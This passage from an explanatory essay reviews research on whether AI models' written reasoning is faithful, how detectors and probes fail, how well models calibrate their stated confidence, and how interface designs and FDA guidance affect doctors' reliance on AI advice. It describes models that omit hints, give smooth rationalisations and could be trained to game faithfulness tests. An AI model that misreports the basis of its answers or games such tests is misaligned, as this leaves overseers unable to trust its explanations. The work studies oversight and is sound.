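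Two other tests scored far lower. A test that inserts words into the input scored 0.00 throughout, and a prediction test never scored above 0.08. These scores are misleading because both tests give a simple verdict, and the researchers counted a tie between the two explanations as a failure. A tie means the test didn't distinguish the explanations, but it didn't rank the wrong one higher either. When the researchers switched the dots test from measuring changes in probability to giving a simple verdict, its score on one task fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

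The set-up was also artificial, because the researchers created most of the false beliefs by stating them in the prompt and wrote most of the explanations themselves. In a smaller comparison, scores were generally lower when the model wrote the explanations, so the table may overstate how well the tests work.

### Reasoning labelled by people

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, instead had two experts label more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models for faithfulness. The experts couldn't see the models' real reasoning either, so they looked for visible flaws, such as skipped steps or evidence chosen to suit the answer. They agreed closely only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. A smooth rationalisation without visible flaws would presumably have passed as faithful.

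*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used these labels to compare several ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen unfaithful example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
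|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the reasoning and judges it | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Check whether each step follows from earlier ones | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Remove steps and see whether the answer changes | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A baseline that used only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, better than every method except the language-model judge. No automatic metric was detectably better than guessing on wrong answers, where users most need help.

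The step-removal test did worse than guessing, so it tended to rate the reasoning that experts had labelled unfaithful as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A model that can solve a problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer survives the removal, whereas a model justifying an answer it couldn't reach by itself depends on every line of the justification. The test therefore seems to measure how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is true.

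The judge performed best in the table, but the test favoured it. Like the experts, it read the reasoning and looked for signs of trouble, so both could miss the same convincing rationalisations. The experts also probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels. The judge's 0.78 is good evidence that it can imitate a careful reader, but weaker evidence that it can detect what such a reader would miss.

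### How far the tests agree

Agreement among several imperfect tests would be some reassurance. Closely related tests do agree. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of measuring how much the same edits changed a model's output correlated at 0.67 or higher. Tests that work differently agree much less. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared a new metric with older ones on a single small model and found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30.

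The same faithfulness test can give different results depending on how the reasoning is marked. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of marking the reasoning given with the 10,276 answers that had changed in Young's earlier hint experiments. A search for telltale phrases found that 74.4% disclosed the hint, the same search combined with a panel of three language models found 82.6%, and the original judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found 69.7%.

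The gap was widest for the hint that a Stanford professor favoured an option. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of these cases as disclosed, while Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method counted the hint as disclosed, and in two cases only Claude did. Evidently the model usually mentioned the professor, and the two methods differed on whether a mention was enough. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 by one method and seventh by the other. A company could therefore improve its published faithfulness score by switching methods, without changing its model.

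A statistically significant result doesn't show that a faithfulness metric is reliable. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several metrics on two models expected to differ in faithfulness. All of them found a significant difference, but one ranked the models in the opposite order from the one expected.

### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is, because they confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A few paragraphs can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so any written reasoning leaves a lot out, possibly including the hint.

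At least 80% of the reasoning from three small models was unfaithful by the usual hint test. In a different test, replacing the reasoning that had failed with dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so some of that reasoning was at least contributing to the answer.

They also took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The model still became more likely to choose the hinted option. The hint had therefore worked partly through the written reasoning, which can't have been just a story added afterwards.

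In another experiment, the researchers sampled many responses to each question. With the professor's hint, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 responses from the Gemma model disclosed it. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out. That may be right, but if every response were equally likely to disclose the hint, a 13% chance per response would be enough to produce this result. Someone who read only one response would then find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For two less conversational kinds of hint, sampling more responses from the small models made little difference to the chance of disclosure.

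The language model used as a judge in this study was also poor at detecting disclosure. Only 36% of the cases it marked as disclosing a hint did, and it found only 31% of the cases that disclosed one. The researchers repeated the dots test using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, and that the rate at which models disclose hints shouldn't be called a faithfulness rate. But this distinction doesn't help a user much. If the software copied the ward's usual dose, the doctor needs to know that, whether the note beside it is false or merely incomplete.

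### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for evidence that never appears in its text. For example, Angdembay and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, to detect unfaithful reasoning. On wrong answers from Llama 3.1, where the automatic metrics had failed, a probe scored 0.67. It also detected different cases from the language-model judge, so combining the two worked slightly better than using the judge alone.

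However, the same method gave no significant results on wrong answers from another model, Qwen 2.5, and a probe trained on wrong answers didn't work on right ones. A hospital therefore couldn't use one probe everywhere, and with a closed model it would have to rely on the developer to build one.

Examining models' internal workings has become more urgent. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand its models completely to safety work that should produce results in 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, even a perfect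 test of written reasoning will cover less of how a model reaches its answers.

Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The J++ lens, a recent tool, identifies the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, but they present this work as preliminary. Such a tool may reveal the model's real reasons more accurately than the model's own account does, but its output is also an explanation, and somebody has to test whether it is faithful.

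### What a passed test tells the user

Suppose an interface tests each explanation before showing it. The test passes 80% of faithful explanations and, by mistake, 30% of unfaithful ones, which makes it roughly as good as the language-model judge. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues used, 963 of 1,303 explanations were faithful, or 74%. The chance that an explanation is faithful once it has passed is

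**(0.74 × 0.80) ÷ (0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.30) ≈ 0.88**

Passing the test raises the chance that an explanation is faithful from 74% to 88%, so about one in eight of the explanations that pass are unfaithful. A failure is harder to interpret, because about 45% of the explanations that fail are faithful.

The experts' labels also show what a pass would tell the user about the answer.

| Explanation and answer | Number | Number that pass |
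|---|---|---|
| Faithful, right answer | 682 | 546 |
| Faithful, wrong answer | 281 | 225 |
| Unfaithful, right answer | 107 | 32 |
| Unfaithful, wrong answer | 233 | 70 |
| Total | 1,303 | 873 |

Overall, 61% of the answers were right, compared with 66% of those whose explanations passed the test. A perfect test would have raised this only to 71%, because 281 of the 963 faithful explanations came with wrong answers.

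The calculation also overstates how well the test works on wrong answers, where it matters most. It assumes the same error rates for right and wrong answers, but the automatic metrics seem unable to tell faithful from unfaithful explanations when the answer is wrong. With such a test, the explanation of a wrong answer would have a 55% chance of being faithful both before and after it passed.

A user might take a pass to mean that the explanation is faithful, that the answer is right, or that there is no need to check. A pass is evidence that the explanation is faithful, but the table shows that it is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Whether to check also depends on how long the check takes and how much harm an error would do. In the earlier example, a check took five minutes, found 80% of errors and saved 600 minutes for each error found. At the error rates in the table, the average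 saving would be 189 minutes without the test and 162 minutes after a pass, so checking is worthwhile either way.

A right answer doesn't show that skipping the check was sensible. A doctor who signs a correct dose without reading it has been lucky, because she would have signed a wrong one too. But if a system's errors are rare enough and easy enough to fix, the user can reasonably skip the check without seeing any explanation. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify a system's predictions against real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards, and they are right when the decision is whether to skip the check.

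A faithful explanation can still help a doctor reject a dose that rests on a bad reason, a patient challenge a decision, or a developer find a fault that affects many cases. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is too strong for explanations the user can check, such as the contract clause quoted to the tenant.

### Before an interface cites a test

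A label such as "explanation verified" would lead users to assume that the answer is right and doesn't need checking. A developer would need to show several things about the test to justify even the narrower claim that the explanation is probably faithful.

- It has known error rates. The developer should publish how often the test passes unfaithful explanations and fails faithful ones, on the model and the kind of question that users will bring to it. The figures should be separate for right and wrong answers, because a good average can hide a test that fails whenever the model is wrong.
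- It works on the single case. A disclosure rate or a prediction score describes a model over many questions, while the user has one explanation in front of them. The test must also be quick enough to run on it. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, one method, which makes a model forget individual reasoning steps, takes about 25 minutes per explanation even on a small model.
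- It still works after developers have trained models to pass it. *Position* (2026) proposes training models directly on tests of this kind, which might make their explanations more faithful. But a model could pass every hint test by mentioning everything in the prompt, and readers would be no wiser about what had influenced the answer. A developer who trains on one test should therefore judge the result with a different kind of test that played no part in the training.

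None of the tests described here has met all of these conditions. If one did, the interface could replace "explanation verified" with a more useful message, such as "about one in eight explanations that pass this test are unfaithful, and the answer may still be wrong".

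## Confidence scores and enforced pauses

An interface can show how confident the model is in an answer instead of explaining it. A doctor who sees "95% confident" beside one dose and "60% confident" beside another can quickly decide which to check first. This helps her only if the numbers match how often the doses are right and she responds to them sensibly. Another approach is to make the user think before accepting an answer, for example by imposing a wait.

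### Measuring confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

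**ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|**

The table shows this calculation for 123 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to questions for which the evidence was buried. The figures come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six AI labs.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
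|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 2 | 75% | 0% | 75 | 1.2 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 86% | 33% | 53 | 1.3 |
| 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 17 | 16.3 |

The contributions add up to 18.8 points, or an ECE of about 0.19. Four of the five answers with lower scores were wrong, so those scores were useful warnings, but another 22 wrong answers had scores of 90% or more.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and it depends on how researchers group the answers. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 50 answers, of which 90% are right, and 90% confidence to another 50, of which 70% are right. These scores are misleading, because the answers with lower scores are right more often. With a separate group for each score, the ECE is 0.20. With one wide group, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 80%, so the ECE is zero.

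### Why a calibrated score can fail on the single case

Suppose two systems each suggest 100 doses and get 80 right. One gives every dose the same confidence score, and the other varies its scores.

| System and stated confidence | Doses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores: 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Varied scores: 90% | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Varied scores: 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. From the uniform score, a doctor can learn how good the system is overall, but not which doses to check. If she has time for 20 checks, she will find about four of the errors. With the varied scores, she can check the 20 doses marked 40% and find 12.

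In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about a model that always states 60% confidence, and argue that researchers should put discrimination ahead of calibration. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the uniform scores have an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, and the varied scores have an AUC of 0.75.

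Yona and colleagues found that published AUCs for real models answering factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would mean discarding 52% of its correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it would become negligible only at 0.95 or above.

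Even a well-calibrated score describes a group of cases. One in ten of the doses marked 90% is wrong, and the doctor can't tell from the score whether she is looking at that one. Her patient may also be unlike most of the group. If the 90% doses are right for 95% of adults but only 70% of children, and one patient in five is a child, the score is calibrated overall but far too high for a children's ward.

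Developers can often fix calibration by relabelling the scores, but this doesn't improve discrimination. If GPT-5.6 Sol's interface showed "81%" wherever it now shows about 98%, the ECE in the first table would fall to nearly zero. Users would have a more accurate idea of the model's overall reliability, but they still wouldn't know which of the 118 answers to doubt.

### How well current models state their confidence

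ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

**(stated probability − outcome)²**

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score needs no groups and rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the example of the doses, the uniform scores get 0.16 and the varied ones 0.12.

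Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different things, because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The conclusion is right, but the top of their ranking is weak evidence for it, since the two leading models tied to three decimal places. The models at the bottom are better evidence, because several were reasonably accurate and still scored worse than an honest guesser.

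These models are no longer the latest, but the newer ones in the audit of agents had similar problems. On the audit's easier "clean" material, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on that material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. "95% confident" can therefore mean quite different things in two assistants, and someone who switches between them can't see this from the screen.

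A model's confidence can be somewhat informative even on unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The researchers dropped 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. Its scores predicted which ones it would settle with an AUC of 0.714, which is respectable given that the selection had already excluded conjectures it rated below 50%. A mathematician could use such scores to decide which problem to try first, but it would be a mistake to accept a proof because of a high score.

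*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that ECE comes from research on classifiers, which give one answer per question, while an agent must repeatedly choose whether to act, look for evidence, check its work or ask for help. A good ECE score on final answers doesn't show that a coding agent will stop and ask before it deletes something.

### How people respond to confidence scores

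In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to confidence labels. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. The paper reports the results as odds, which the table converts to percentages.

| AI's stated confidence | People who started right and ended wrong after wrong advice | People who started wrong and stayed wrong despite right advice |
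|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 35% |
| Medium | 7% | 59% |
| Low | 12% | 86% |

Advice given with high confidence made people much more willing to give up a right answer for a wrong one, and low confidence led most to reject advice that would have corrected them. People also rated high-confidence advice as more useful (2.48 out of four, against 1.87 for low-confidence advice). Whether the confidence was deserved made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

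In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was "well calibrated" and by only two points when it was "miscalibrated". The researchers used these words in an unusual sense, counting a single piece of advice as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. A system that always met this standard would have perfect discrimination, whereas a system calibrated in the usual sense is sometimes wrong with high confidence. The 20-point rise therefore shows how much people could gain from a score that reliably identifies errors, which no current model has.

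The high and low labels were right on eight puzzles and wrong on seven, so participants would have lost little by ignoring them. Evidently, most still took them into account. However, everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences between the rows may come from the puzzles.

People might learn to discount a confidence score if they noticed that it was unreliable. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify which of three American cities a photo showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photos without feedback. In the second, another 126 learned at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and received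 feedback during practice. The table shows how many people recognised that the scores were unreliable and how much the AI's advice improved their accuracy on 30 further photos.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the problem, without help | Accuracy gain, without help | Noticed the problem, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
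| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

Without being told that the AI's confidence score was miscalibrated, most people took it at face value. Telling them helped them notice the problem but hardly improved their decisions. People with the overconfident AI followed its advice 46% of the time instead of 70%. They followed less bad advice but rejected more good advice, so the gain in accuracy stayed about the same. They also came to distrust the AI's answers, even though these were exactly as accurate as before.

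This suggests that a warning may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues still favour telling users about the bias, because they can't correct for it otherwise. It would be better for the developer to correct the score before users see it, since a computer can turn every 80% into 70% more reliably than a user can.

### What users infer from the wording

Chatbots seldom display a confidence score, so users judge an answer's reliability from how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these judgements with the probability that each model internally assigned to its own answer. Participants saw the answer with the model's explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

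| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about which answers were doubtful, but readers saw very little of it. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also tried explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People understood these phrases and adjusted their estimates. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

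The participants' own answers did not improve, though. Most knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can act on it. These participants had nobody to ask, whereas a doctor can call the pharmacist about a doubtful dose.

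Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should match its internal uncertainty about each answer, so that "I am confident" would mean it would probably give the same answer if asked again. They call this faithful uncertainty. It is easier to test than most faithfulness claims, because anyone can ask the question 20 times and compare the answers. Faithful uncertainty would not catch errors that the model repeats every time, and users may find those errors the most convincing.

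### Making people think first

A forcing function is a design that makes the user think or act before a suggestion can be accepted. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which they stop to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice:

- The user decides alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and can change the decision.
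- The user waits 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claims that the AI is processing the image.
- The user sees the suggestion only after clicking a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient, with the three forcing functions combined because their results did not differ significantly.

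| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with an explanation and a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person accepted its choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: person picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

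If accuracy rose from 8% to 27% on a quarter of the meals but by only one point overall, it must have fallen from about 72% to 67% on the other meals. People rejected more of the AI's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. On this rough estimate, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing functions may have helped people tell right choices from wrong ones a little better, as well as making them more cautious. The paper doesn't test this directly.

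Users found the forcing functions more complex. On average, they also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system, though these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people handled the AI's mistakes best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by user satisfaction would probably choose one that lets more errors through.

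Buçinca and colleagues report that the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got the whole task right, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But the two groups improved almost equally at picking the ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points, so the evidence for a widening gap between them is mixed. Only the group that enjoys effortful thinking significantly disliked being made to think.

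### Adapting to the user's trust

A forcing function applied to everyone also slows down people who are already suspicious of the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to intervene only when needed. Each layperson answered 30 science questions, and each doctor made 30 diagnoses. For every problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

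Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected their next decision. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

When a trust rating was below five, the system included a supporting explanation with the next answer. When the rating was above eight, it included a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong, much like the second half of a two-sided explanation. The researchers measured total inappropriate reliance, which is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

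| Intervention | When it appeared | Reduction in the targeted error | Reduction in total inappropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Low trust | 13–31% (under-reliance) | 9–38% |
| Counter-explanation | High trust | 10–23% (over-reliance) | 19–36% |

The sum equals 100% when people accept right and wrong answers equally often, so it can't fall merely because they become more cautious. These results therefore show that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The headline figure of 38% is the best result from several settings, and it covers only moments when trust was low and the person had disagreed with the AI. Showing the same explanations all the time generally helped less.

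The system also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. When people's trust was low or high, the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers grew from 17 to 32 percentage points, and the share of their final decisions that were correct rose from 58% to 68%. Each condition had only 30 people.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses separately. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the answer before they could decide, which reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the system delayed the answer by ten seconds while showing the message "AI is thinking", but this did not help. The difference makes sense because a wait gives people time to find a fault but no new reason to accept an answer. The message was also untrue, since the system did no extra thinking, so any trust it gained would have come from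 deceiving people.

Outside an experiment, few people would rate their trust after every answer or find out immediately whether they were right, so the researchers tried to estimate trust from what had happened in the session, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. None of their five methods was good at identifying moments of high or low trust.

Fixed thresholds also push everyone's trust towards the middle, however reliable the system is, because users with high trust always see counterarguments and users with low trust always see reassurance. A trust rating of nine is reasonable for a system that is right 99% of the time, and a rating of three for one that is usually wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing trust with the system's reliability, which a hospital could do only after measuring how often the system is right.

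### Fewer wrong acceptances without better judgement

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o. The first added a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. The second highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave the argument but left out the answer, so people had to work it out. The 400 participants first answered each question on their own, and the researchers made sure much of the advice was wrong.

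The table shows results on US law school admission test questions for people whose first answer differed from the AI's. It adds d′, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Presentation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

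Leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice, and neither significantly improved the paper's measure of appropriate reliance. Each condition had fewer than 200 usable answers, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The trade-off was clear in the other task, which was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Leaving out the final number cut the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. People became less willing to use the advice, but their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) stayed at about 0.3.

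The disclaimer's success on the law questions is surprising, because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so users could not tell from it which answers were wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to reread the argument. But the disclaimer had no clear effect on appropriate reliance in the jar task, and the law result may be luck, since the study made several comparisons and this one fell just under the usual threshold (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, since people learn to ignore repeated warnings.

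In the law questions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting advice than after making the right choice. A hospital that tested such designs by asking doctors how sure they felt could easily keep the wrong one. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing each one with users.

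### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ in how much time and patience they demand, and the more expensive ones are not always more effective.

| Remedy | Cost to the user | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A glance | Depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Forcing function | A wait, a click or a first answer every time, and a system that seems more complex | Perhaps a small gain, along with more caution |
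| Explanations adapted to trust | A trust rating after every answer, and extra reading when trust is low or high | Improved in most settings |
| Disclaimer | One sentence, and a lower rating for helpfulness | Improved on one of two tasks |
| Highlighted words | More reading, and lower ratings for accuracy and helpfulness | No clear gain |
| Answer left out | Up to nearly twice as long on the advice, and a lower rating for helpfulness | No clear gain |

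Enforced pauses take more time per error prevented when errors are rare. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing functions kept people from accepting about 16 of every 100 wrong suggestions. If a 30-second wait has the same effect when a system is wrong a quarter of the time, it takes 25 waits, or about 12 minutes, to prevent one error. For a system that is wrong once in 100 suggestions, it takes 625 waits, or more than five hours. If people also rejected right suggestions at the rate implied by the estimate for that experiment, they would turn down about 30 of them during those 625 waits.

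Five hours may be worth spending to prevent a fatal overdose, but few doctors would put up with it for long. People tend to stop paying attention to a check that almost never finds anything, as the programmers did when they stopped reading permission prompts. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would also stop paying attention during forced pauses.

A hospital could reduce the time spent on pauses by using the confidence score to decide when to impose them. With the varied scores in the earlier example, a 30-second pause before all 100 doses would take 50 minutes. Pausing before only the 20 doses marked 40% would take ten minutes and cover 12 of the 20 errors. If the pause worked equally well on every error, preventing each one would take about five minutes of waiting instead of 16. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing functions only where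 they are likely to improve the decision.

The other eight wrong doses would then arrive with a score of 90% and no pause. Doctors might reasonably take the missing pause as a sign that a dose was safe, and check it less carefully than they would have without any scores. To test this, the hospital could plant errors among the high-scoring doses in a simulation and count how many the doctors catch with and without the selective pauses.

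## What regulators and developers ask for

Most rules on human oversight require that users be able to check an AI suggestion, but not that they actually check it. Regulators seldom ask how many errors users catch, although a hospital can measure this for its doctors by planting wrong doses in a simulation.

Being able to check and actually checking can be far apart, because a user has to do two things to catch an error:

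**share of errors caught = share of wrong suggestions the user checks × share of those checks that find the error**

Suppose a doctor checks one in five suggested doses and finds the error in 80% of the wrong doses she checks. She catches 16% of all the errors. If clearer information on the screen helps her find the error in 95% of the wrong doses she checks, she catches 19%. If she instead checks two in five doses and still finds 80% of the errors in those, she catches 32%. Rules about what software must display mostly affect how well a check works, although making checks quicker may also lead her to do more of them.

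### The FDA's four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, like a heart monitor. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises doctors, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It isn't intended to analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
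2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Software that meets all four criteria isn't a device, so it can reach hospitals without FDA review. The fourth criterion therefore matters most for calibrated trust, because it replaces the regulator's review with the doctor's. If she approves the recommendations without reviewing them, possibly nobody outside the company has checked them.

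The FDA's guidance on how to meet the legal criteria is only advice. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version argued that the FDA had added conditions that weren't in the statute. The agency issued a looser version on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it did so without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner's stated aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The current text, issued on 29 January, makes only a minor correction to that version.

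### What exempt software should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
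- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Developers may use another approach if it also allows an independent review. The FDA also wants them to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader.

A doctor can learn from the study results how reliable the software is in general and whether the developer tested it on patients like hers. The facts about the individual patient are more useful for deciding which dose to check. A note that the kidney result is missing, for example, is a good reason to recalculate a dose that depends on that result.

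However, much of this can go in the labelling, which a doctor may not read while writing an order. Most participants in the chatbot experiment with sources never opened one, even though the sources were a click away.

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program is regulated as a device. Both programs rank drugs using the outcomes of earlier clinical studies. The first ranks cancer drugs and is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient. The second ranks treatments for depression without doing either, so it is a device. The FDA doesn't mention in either example how often the program is right or how often doctors notice when it is wrong.

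In the exempt example, the doctor "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies, but the FDA doesn't ask the developer to confirm that she does. The guidance mentions usability testing in one sentence, saying that developers may need it "in some cases" to evaluate whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Most exempt software can therefore be sold without evidence that doctors can find its errors or that they do so in practice.

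The FDA also seems to want the real reasons for a recommendation. In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and the FDA objects partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the program's suggestions. But the agency doesn't ask for a test of whether the listed variables are the ones that mattered. A developer could run a removal test on old cases, and even an imperfect test would be better than trusting the list because it looks sensible.

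### Automation bias and urgent decisions

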